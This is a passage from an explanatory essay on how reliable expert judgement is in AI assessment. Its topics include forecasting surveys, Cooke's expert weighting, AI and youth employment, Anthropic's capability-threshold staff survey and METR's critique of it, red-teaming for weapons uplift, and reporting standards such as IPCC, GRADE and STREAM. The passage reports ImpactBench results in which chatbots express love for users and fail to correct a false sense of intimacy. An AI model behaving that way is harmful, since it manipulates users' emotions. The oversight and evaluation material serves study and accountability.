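These inconsistencies make the individual dates hard to rely on. Changes between surveys are somewhat more informative, since the wording stayed much the same, and both dates became earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. But the changes are an imperfect guide too, because researchers in the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 narrower milestones that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016. The results also depend on who answers. Only about 10% of those invited responded to the 2024 survey, and researchers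 at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less.

### A question about other experts

Researchers can also cause confusion when they try to make a vague question scoreable. The first LEAP report said the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. In fact the panel had answered a different question, about what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows that the two can have quite different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. She should then answer

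0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36.

A reader would mistake her 36% for her own probability of rapid progress. The question was three and a half pages long and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it, so some panellists probably gave their own probability anyway, and nobody can now separate the two kinds of answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the mistake, which affected one of the report's 18 questions and is no reason to dismiss the rest. It said it had asked experts to predict how a panel would vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the votes. It later used a similar method to ask about artificial general intelligence, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. titotal accepts the institute's reason but would also ask experts for their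 own probability, even though nobody could score it. Asking for both seems better, because most readers want to know what the experts believe about AI.

A commenter on titotal's post raised a different problem, which is that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher by 2030. An expert who expected less than that had no matching scenario to choose, and the list may have led experts to think faster progress was normal.

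### Rating what AI can already do

Experts can disagree just as much about the present. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked 11 computer scientists which questions in its tests of adult reading and arithmetic AI could answer. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) reports that, on average, they thought AI could answer about 80% of the reading questions and about two-thirds of the arithmetic ones.

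The experts agreed fairly well about AI's ability in reading but split into optimists and pessimists about arithmetic. Much of the split came from different ideas of what "AI" meant. Some imagined a separate program for each kind of question, and others a single system that could handle them all. A clearer question might have resolved this difference, which more knowledge of AI would not have done.

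The OECD later gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions from PISA, its school tests for 15-year-olds. The models did better than the average student in reading and science but worse in mathematics. This fits the experts' view that AI was stronger at reading than at arithmetic, but the check is rough because the models took a school test and the experts had rated AI on a test for adults.

To score such ratings properly, researchers would need to compare them with a model's answers question by question, because totals can match despite many individual errors. The same problem can occur when an LLM judge grades proofs.

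### Weighting experts by their record

If some experts judge better than others, it makes sense to give the better ones more influence on the final estimate. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method for this that he calls the classical model. Each expert estimates the quantities of interest, along with others that the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the low value, a 50% chance of lying below the middle one and a 95% chance of lying below the high one.

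Her three values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true results. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would have about one result in the lowest band, nine in each middle band and one in the highest. If five results fell in each band instead, half of them would be outside the range that should have contained 90%, which would mean she was badly overconfident.

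Cooke measures the mismatch between the observed shares s and the intended shares p with

I = Σ s ln(s / p).

In this case each s is 0.25, which gives

I = 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.45) ≈ 0.51.

For N questions, Cooke compares 2NI with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard way to find the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large. That probability is the expert's calibration score. Here 2NI is about 20.4, so her score is about 0.0001. The next table shows how quickly the score falls as more results land outside the expert's range.

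| Results in the four bands | Outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 of 20 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 of 20 | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product is the expert's weight, except that an expert whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight. Calibration usually affects the weight far more than information does. If one expert has a calibration score of 0.62 and another has 0.006 but twice the information score, the first gets about 98% of their combined weight.

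The evidence that weighting experts by their performance on test questions beats a simple average is mixed but fairly encouraging. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, re-examined 33 studies, calculating the weights from 80% of the test questions and checking them on the rest. On a measure that combines calibration and information, the weighted estimates beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. However, this advantage came mainly from greater precision, and the weighted estimates were somewhat less well calibrated on new questions than the simple average.

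Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, found a much less convincing advantage. When he left out one test question at a time, the weighted estimates did better in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke has replied that this procedure is biased against his method. Clemen's underlying worry is still reasonable, because two more results outside an expert's range can cut her score from 0.62 to 0.10, and with 20 questions that difference may be partly luck.

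The method also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the questions of interest. Whether that holds for AI depends a lot on which test questions the analyst chooses. Superforecasters have an excellent record in geopolitics, so a test on that subject would give them most of the weight. Yet they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more than the experts did in the tournament and more than anyone in Steinhardt's contests. Recent AI benchmarks would be a better test for forecasts of next year's scores, but they may not help in choosing whom to believe about the risks of the next century, since accuracy in the tournament did not predict people's views on those risks.

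## Judgements of societal effects and danger thresholds

Cooke's method for weighting experts requires test questions that resemble the question being studied and have known answers. Nobody has such questions for whether AI will leave young people worse off, or whether a new model could help someone make a weapon. Experts on these subjects find out late, if ever, whether they were right, and even if they do, they may be unable to tell what AI contributed.

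Some parts of these questions can still be tested. Someone who says that AI will harm young workers is making four claims: that AI can do their work, that employers will use it that way, that young people will lose jobs or pay as a result, and that this loss outweighs what others gain. An economist may have good data on one of these claims and only an opinion about another.

| Part of the question | Young people's jobs | Help with biological weapons | Can data settle it? |
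|---|---|---|---|
| What can the system do? | The tasks of a junior employee | Give correct advice that a person can follow | Largely, through tests and controlled trials |
| How will people use it? | To replace beginners or to assist them | Very few will try, with unknown skills and money | Partly for jobs, hardly for rare crimes |
| What follows? | Fewer junior jobs, or different ones | An attack, or nothing | Partly for jobs, if researchers can isolate the cause |
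| Is that good? | Depends on how one weighs beginners against customers and other staff | An attack is plainly bad, but people differ on what to give up to prevent one | No |

### Young people in exposed jobs

Economists can at least measure employment closely. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But employment among people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

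The 19% figure compares employment in two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the more exposed group fell by 11% (1.10 × 0.81 = 0.89). If it had grown by 25% in the less exposed group, it would also have grown in the more exposed group, by about 1%.

The main dispute is about the cause, and remote work is one rival explanation. AI is best at work done on a screen, much of which people can do from home. Employers with remote staff may find beginners hard to train and prefer to hire experienced people. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI would then do badly while their older colleagues did not, even if AI had no effect.

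In an earlier version of their study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) left out occupations suited to remote work, and their results held. This is fairly good evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation. But jobs that are exposed to AI and can't be done from home are probably an unusual group, so the results for them may not apply to programmers or marketing staff.

Fortune (2026) reports that critics, including economists at Google, objected as soon as the study appeared. The timing gives some reason for doubt. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. If hiring was already falling, something else must have started the decline, perhaps the sharp rise in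 interest rates. But higher interest rates explain less well why the gap kept widening into 2026. Both causes may have contributed, and the payroll records alone can't show how much each did.

Another researcher, Wu, found no spike in unemployment among graduates, but both findings can be true. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, and a graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed. If 25 out of 100 young graduates would normally hold exposed jobs, a 19% gap removes about five of them. If three of those five people find other work and one returns to study, unemployment rises by only one percentage point.

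Researchers also depend on expert judgement before they look at any payroll data, because they need ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI. If the raters make random mistakes, some exposed jobs will be put in the wrong group, and the measured gap between groups will usually be too small. If they tend to rate all office work as exposed, the gap may include the effects of other changes in office work since 2022.

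Brookings, a research institute in Washington, describes research on AI and jobs as still early. Several of the best-known studies compare jobs' exposure to AI with employment trends. Better evidence would come from comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times, or from a firm that introduced it in randomly chosen teams. Such studies could show whether AI reduces junior hiring in those firms, but not whether jobs appear elsewhere in the economy or whether cheaper services for customers make up for a harder start in working life.

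### A benchmark of effects on people

Measuring effects on users takes time, so some researchers score chatbots' behaviour instead. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, collected 809 criteria from 26 benchmarks. The criteria cover desirable behaviour, such as encouraging a user to see other people, and undesirable behaviour, such as expressing love for the user. A language model played a teenager or an adult in six-turn conversations with ten AI models, and an LLM judge scored the results. Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%.

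Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that these scores describe behaviour under test conditions, not effects on users. Of the four parts, the benchmark measures what the models do and simulates how people use them. It relies on earlier research for the consequences of that use, and each of its criteria includes a judgement about what is good.

Nineteen outside experts in psychology, communication and related fields reviewed a sample covering 18 of the criteria. On four criteria, four or five of the experts rated the same conversations as pass, borderline or fail.

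| Criterion | Raters agreeing exactly | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests breaks or limits to the conversation | 70.4% | 0.54 |
| Corrects a false sense of intimacy | 73.3% | 0.52 |
| Encourages real-world social connection | 70.0% | 0.50 |
| Helps learners work through a problem in steps | 44.4% | 0.12 |

Each row is based on nine conversations, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did not calculate error margins, so the small differences among the first three rows mean little. The low agreement about learning stands out more. The wording of the criterion may have contributed, because the experts' comments distinguished support for a learner's own reasoning from step-by-step instructions, and the criterion did not separate the two clearly enough.

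Better wording could fix that and could also settle whether online friends count as "real-world" connection, as some experts asked. Some experts also questioned whether feeling close to an AI system is always harmful, which rewording can't resolve. A long-term study could show whether users who feel this way become lonelier, but people might still disagree about whether feeling close to a chatbot is harmful for someone who is content.

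The LLM judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, a kappa of 0.667. If this covers the same 36 conversations, that is 30 agreements, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 68% to 92%. A majority verdict is also a weak standard on the learning criterion, where most pairs of experts disagreed.

The experts were also unsure whether the conversations tested the right thing. In 33 assessments, they judged the examples adequate 20 times and inadequate three times, and were uncertain ten times. On one set of criteria about AI intruding on users' planning, all ten models failed every test of undesirable behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues sensibly want to recheck the rubric before attributing the failures to the models.

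The benchmark is still useful for finding behaviour that deserves a closer look. To test whether its criteria predict real effects, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to chatbots that score well or badly on it, then measure the volunteers' learning or social contact some months later.

### Staff surveys and red-teaming

AI developers need much quicker answers when they decide whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has a threshold for AI research and development (R&D), because a model that could do this work might speed up AI progress beyond people's ability to keep it safe. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of independent work. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains.

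The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who put the chance at 45% would give the same answers as 16 who put it at 0.1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

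Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted this as a "no".

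Anthropic followed up only on the survey answers that implied danger. Checking surprising answers is reasonable, since people do misread survey questions, but checking only those on one side can bias the results. Suppose three people misread the question in a way that raised their answers and three in a way that lowered them. Following up only on the high answers corrects the first three mistakes and leaves the three answers that are too low. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

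The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's opening lines described it to staff as a main input on "ruling out or in" the next safety level, and the key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". The respondents had an interest in the result because they worked for the company that wanted to release the model, but they also knew the model's weaknesses better than most outsiders.

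METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests, rather than the survey, and on months of use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. This was much better feedback than the survey could provide, but it came after the release. METR also objected that a model could greatly speed up AI research without replacing researchers entirely, so ruling out full automation was not enough.

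METR was not fully independent in this review, because it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. However, Anthropic removed nothing, and the criticism METR published was severe enough to suggest that it had not held back for fear of a veto.

Anthropic later polled 130 research staff, and their median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model raised their output about fourfold (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). Even in this larger sample, the staff may have overestimated their gains, as METR had found programmers did.

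To assess weapons risks, developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they obtain. A specialist who extracts a workable method has shown that the model can provide it. If she fails, she may have asked the wrong questions. She also can't safely test a method for making a new weapon, so she has to judge from its description whether it would work.

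Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In June 2026 it decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July it placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. A model can therefore pose considerable danger and still fall below the higher threshold. Experts may disagree about whether a model crosses a threshold even when they agree about what it can do.

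### The R&D Automation Index and the speed of progress

In September 2026 Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's AI research Claude performs. The index does not depend on asking staff, and it uses a scale devised by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the levels. At level 3, AI collaborates with people and does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works with no person involved.

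Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on Slack messages and other internal records.

Using a model as the judge lets Anthropic rate far more work than people could read. But the model has to infer from office messages who did what, and it may share Claude's idea of what leading a task involves. Outside specialists could check its ratings by rating a random sample of the same records. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor these figures with access similar to that of its own risk teams. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic also says other developers could reproduce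 the index. A comparison between companies would mean more if the same people or the same model rated each company's work.

The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much Claude improved. If many tasks were just short of level 4 in February, a modest improvement would have raised them all to that level.

Nor does the index show how much faster research has become. Suppose its shares represent the time that work used to take, and AI makes the 26% that it leads five times as fast. Leave the last 10% unchanged, and let g be the speedup on the 64% where AI collaborates. The overall speedup is then

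1 / (0.10 + 0.64/g + 0.26/5).

The same index is compatible with a g of 1.1, which would make research about 1.4 times as fast, and a g of 1.5, which would make it about 1.7 times as fast.

Speed matters because Anthropic's policy has a second threshold for AI research, "dramatic acceleration". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI is the cause rather than, say, more computing power.

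In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 did not cross this threshold. By early November, it had told investors in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic already has, based on METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unpublished evidence.

The geometric midpoint of METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is about two (√(1.3 × 3) ≈ 1.97), so on that estimate alone, the rate of progress is about as likely as not to have doubled. The comparison period somewhat strengthens Cotra's case. According to thezvi, METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI had already made research 10% faster in those months, a doubling since then would be 2.2 times the rate without AI. But the policy refers to the fastest sustained earlier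 rate, which may have been higher than the average over that period.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. thezvi reports that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised one estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. Six weeks earlier, the company had put the speedup at 1.5 or more.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a description of how a company speeds up its research could help a competitor do the same. METR could still publish its main conclusions and identify which ones depended on the missing evidence. It also said much of this evidence had several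 plausible interpretations, so full publication would probably not have ended the disagreement.

Anthropic has conflicting interests here. A crossed threshold can bring costly safeguards, while a company selling shares may want investors to hear that its research is accelerating, and has legal reasons to warn them of risks. The direction of any bias in its statements is therefore uncertain, which makes the bias hard to correct for.

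### Whether risk probabilities can guide policy

Thresholds matter most to people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and many experts have estimated the probability that it will cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past journeys, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from known physics. Experts estimating the risk of extinction from AI have neither similar past cases nor an established theory, so they rely on their own judgement, which nobody can show is accurate for events of this kind.

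The 2022 forecasting tournament supports this argument. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. With 100 independent, comparable events, researchers could begin to test which estimate was more accurate, because the chance that none of the events happened would be 5% if each had a 3% chance and 68% if each had a 0.38% chance. Extinction offers no such series of events, and if it happened, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

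The usual reply is that governments have to decide anyway. A government that takes no precautions is also acting on a view of the risk, even if it never states a number. Suppose a precaution costs C, a catastrophe would cost H, and the precaution removes a share r of the risk. If p is the probability of catastrophe, the precaution is worthwhile when

p × r × H > C, or p > C / (rH).

If H is 1,000 units and r is 10%, a precaution that costs one unit is worthwhile only if p is above 1%. The AI experts' median is above that threshold and the superforecasters' is below it, so the argument that the numbers are too unreliable is strongest here. If the precaution costs 0.01 units, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and both medians are above it. An unreliable estimate can therefore be good enough to justify a cheap precaution, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents, but useless for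 deciding on an expensive one, such as a long ban on new models.

This reply also has a weakness, because H is no easier to establish than p. Someone who counts the lives of future generations might make H a thousand times larger, and the one-unit precaution would then be worthwhile at any probability above 0.001%. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what would be lost.

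Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, including policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. This avoids much of the dispute, since better cybersecurity, for example, is useful however likely extinction is. But a government that accepted only measures worth having at zero risk would reject every precaution whose sole benefit is preventing a catastrophe, however cheap. In practice it would be treating the probability as zero, which is no better supported than an estimate of 3%.

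Their argument works well against basing an expensive decision on a single published percentage, but it is less persuasive against asking for estimates at all. A minister can ask how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile, then see whether most informed people put the risk above or below that level.

### What structured discussion can add

When there is no outcome to check a judgement against, a careful procedure can still remove some errors. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. After each round, a facilitator summarises everyone's answers and reasons for the group, and the experts can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a prominent colleague.

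The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts argue more directly. Each expert first looks into the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses the differences. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second estimate, without having to agree with the group, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

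Discussion is most useful when experts have understood a question differently or know different facts. It could have revealed early on that some of Anthropic's staff were thinking of another threshold, or that the ImpactBench reviewers disagreed about what it means to help a learner. It is less useful for resolving disagreements about values, though it can help distinguish them from disagreements about facts.

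Discussion among experts can create false confidence, because those who come to agree may only be conforming. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, however, superforecasters and AI experts discussed their forecasts for several months and still did not converge on the risk of extinction. Their disagreement was therefore probably not a simple misunderstanding.

Anthropic could easily run its staff survey this way by asking for percentages instead of offering broad options, discussing the low answers as well as the high ones, and keeping both rounds of estimates. Including outside specialists would help more than adding more staff, who use the same models, hear the same internal news and have the same employer.

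## How reports can state where an expert assessment is weak

METR could find the faults in Anthropic's staff survey because it saw the questions and the answers. Most readers of a report on an AI system see only a conclusion, such as "experts judged the risk to be low", and can't tell whether it rests on 200 blind gradings or on a conversation with three colleagues. Climate scientists, medical researchers and intelligence analysts have faced this problem for longer, and each group has developed a standard way to say how firm an expert conclusion is.

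### The IPCC's scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates confidence in a finding separately from its likelihood. According to the IPCC's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note*, confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far it agrees. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five confidence levels. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* expresses confidence only in words and gives probabilities only for findings that rest on statistical analysis or expert judgement of the odds. Each likelihood term has a fixed range, such as at least 66% for "likely" and at least 90% for "very likely".

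Rating evidence and agreement separately would help in AI evaluation. After the laboratory trial with novices, forecasters largely agreed about how a repeat would turn out, although one small trial was almost the only evidence. An IPCC author could call this "limited evidence, high agreement", whereas "experts are confident" would hide how limited the evidence was. However, agreement raises the IPCC's combined confidence level even when experts agree because they share a mistake.

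The IPCC needed several attempts to get its authors to describe uncertainty in the same terms. In its Fourth Assessment Report, one working group rated evidence and agreement, another combined confidence with likelihood, and the third mostly used likelihood, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* to the note. They differed partly because physicists can calculate the odds of a temperature rise more easily than social scientists can calculate the odds that a policy will work. A preprint, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, still describes the framework as challenging to apply. Experts judging AI's effects on society would probably have similar difficulty.

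Even IPCC authors don't always read the terms as intended. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed them for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022) and found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than other experts did. Respondents also gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", although the guidance gives each term one range. The public has more difficulty. When the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested IPCC sentences on people in 24 countries, most took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought readers closer to the intended meaning, and any report can easily do the same.

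### GRADE's ratings of medical evidence

Medical reviewers often use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from studies that only observe patients usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for any of five reasons: a risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirectness (the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from the ones in question), imprecision, and signs that unwelcome results went unpublished. They can raise it in a few cases, such as when an effect is very large.

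Reviewers rate how certain the evidence is for a particular question, so a well-run trial can still provide weak evidence. The trial with 153 novices would start at high certainty as evidence about AI's help in the laboratory. Reviewers would lower the rating for imprecision, because the interval around the main result was very wide. If the question concerned models released a year later, they would lower it again for indirectness. "Low certainty" would then be a fair rating, and researchers could see from the two reasons what a better study needs.

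GRADE also discourages reviewers from treating opinion as evidence. A panel of specialists must state the observations behind its opinion, and reviewers rate those observations. AI reports would benefit from the same practice, since they often state what experts believe without explaining why.

GRADE's developers recommend fixed wording for each level of certainty. A treatment "reduces" deaths if certainty is high, "probably reduces" them if it is moderate, and "may reduce" them if it is low. People don't always keep careful wording when they repeat a finding. In 2023 Cochrane, a network that publishes medical reviews, updated its review of measures against respiratory viruses, and many commentators announced that it showed masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief called this misleading. The review was about whether promoting mask-wearing slows the spread of infection, and its results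 were inconclusive. The commentators had left out both the question and the uncertainty. People could just as easily repeat a claim that "experts preferred the model's answers" without saying what question the evaluation addressed.

### ICD 203 and the two meanings of "confident"

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (*ICD 203*) requires American intelligence analysts to state how likely an event is and, separately, how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgement. The directive grew out of the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, after which Congress required regular checks on how analysts express uncertainty.

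Two AI experts can both put a risk at 5% but differ in how confident they are in that figure. Similarly, someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who has just been handed a bent coin might also say 50%, but with low confidence, and would change the figure after a few tosses.

Under the directive, confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts should also explain what causes the uncertainty, how far the judgement depends on assumptions, and which new signs would change it. The last requirement is especially useful to readers of an AI report, who then know what to watch for when the next model appears.

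The directive's numerical ranges for likelihood terms differ from the IPCC's, so a 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to an IPCC author. Confidence levels have caused more trouble. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, the 2007 directive did not define them, so agencies used them inconsistently. A specialist commentator in Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* complained that published estimates explained "confidence" in one way and then used it in another, so he could not tell what it meant.

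The agencies check whether analysts follow the standard. According to *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019), two raters assess each product, discuss it and agree on a rating with written comments, and a third checks the result. But if the raters record only the rating they agreed on, nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed without discussion. AI companies have no comparable routine.

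### STREAM and what developers disclose

AI developers publish their safety tests in system cards, also called model cards or model reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for reporting benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities in these documents. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard's 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives to each other, cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers got the model to perform, the model's results, the comparison with humans and how the results were interpreted. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each one where it meets only a stated minimum.

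When experts grade the answers, STREAM asks how many graders there were, what qualifications they had, and how they were recruited. It also asks for the grading instructions, whether grading was blind, how many experts graded each item, how well they agreed, and how the developer settled disagreements. When a model grades the answers, the report should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human graders. STREAM also asks which results would have led to a different conclusion, and whether the developer wrote them down in advance. In one invented example, the developer registers that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, while a higher score would only call for more tests.

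Some of the minimums are lenient. A developer can earn half a point on grader agreement just by stating that it was high, and one whose graders agreed on 80% of answers could state this in good faith even if kappa was below 0.4. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that STREAM assesses the reporting, not the test, so a badly designed evaluation can score full marks if its report makes the poor design clear. That disclosure is still useful because readers can then give the results less weight.

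In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the best-documented tests fully or partly met only about half of the criteria that applied.

| Report | Best-documented test: criteria met at least in part |
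|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

A developer that combined the best practices from all three reports would have met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating concretely what would have overturned the conclusions.

The omissions could change what a reader concluded. OpenAI's report showed no progress from o1 to o3 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, because both scored 59% on a version with one correct choice per question. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, which requires finding every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests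 and plausibly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could disagree with some of their verdicts. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the results reflect ordinary practice rather than compliance with a standard. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of their time, which suggests that typical reports were worse, though newer ones may be better.

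*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), a broader survey, also found large differences between developers. It scored the documentation of 50 models. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80% of the possible score, and most other providers fell below 60%. The scoring cost less than $3 in total, so an automated system must have done most of it, and its scores need checking like any other LLM judge's. The survey also found 947 different section titles, with information about usage under 97 of them, so a disclosure can be hard to find even when a developer has made it.

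*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes short summaries that make evaluations easier to reproduce and understand, and make it easier to hold someone accountable for them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) adds a layer of interpretation to existing reports. For studies of dangerous uplift, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that system cards include scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together, with confidence intervals. This would prevent the common mistake of treating a model's own high score as evidence of uplift, when the model may add little to what a novice achieves.

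### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes the evidence on risks as "uneven". The evidence is robust for AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security, but for risks from future capabilities it comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

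Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release don't reliably predict what a system will do in use. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. Developers also keep much of the relevant information to themselves, and for most risks there is little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. Bengio and colleagues say that such gaps limit what any current assessment can claim with confidence.

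The report marks a reference with an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work at such a company. Other reports could easily do the same. The asterisk appears beside the claim as well as in the list of references, so readers see the possible conflict of interest as they read the claim. A paper with a minority of company authors gets no asterisk, nor does one that a company paid for but did not write.

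Unlike the IPCC, Bengio and colleagues describe the strength of evidence in prose rather than giving each finding a confidence level. This avoids labels that readers would interpret in different ways. It also makes it hard to see quickly which of two findings is firmer, and the next edition will have no earlier ratings to compare with.

### A minimum disclosure for expert claims

Few readers will study 28 criteria for every claim, so the list below has eight items for any claim that rests on expert judgement. Each item is there because leaving it out would have misled readers about a study described earlier.

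| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who judged, and how the project chose them | Twelve people with teaching experience all missed an error about cell division |
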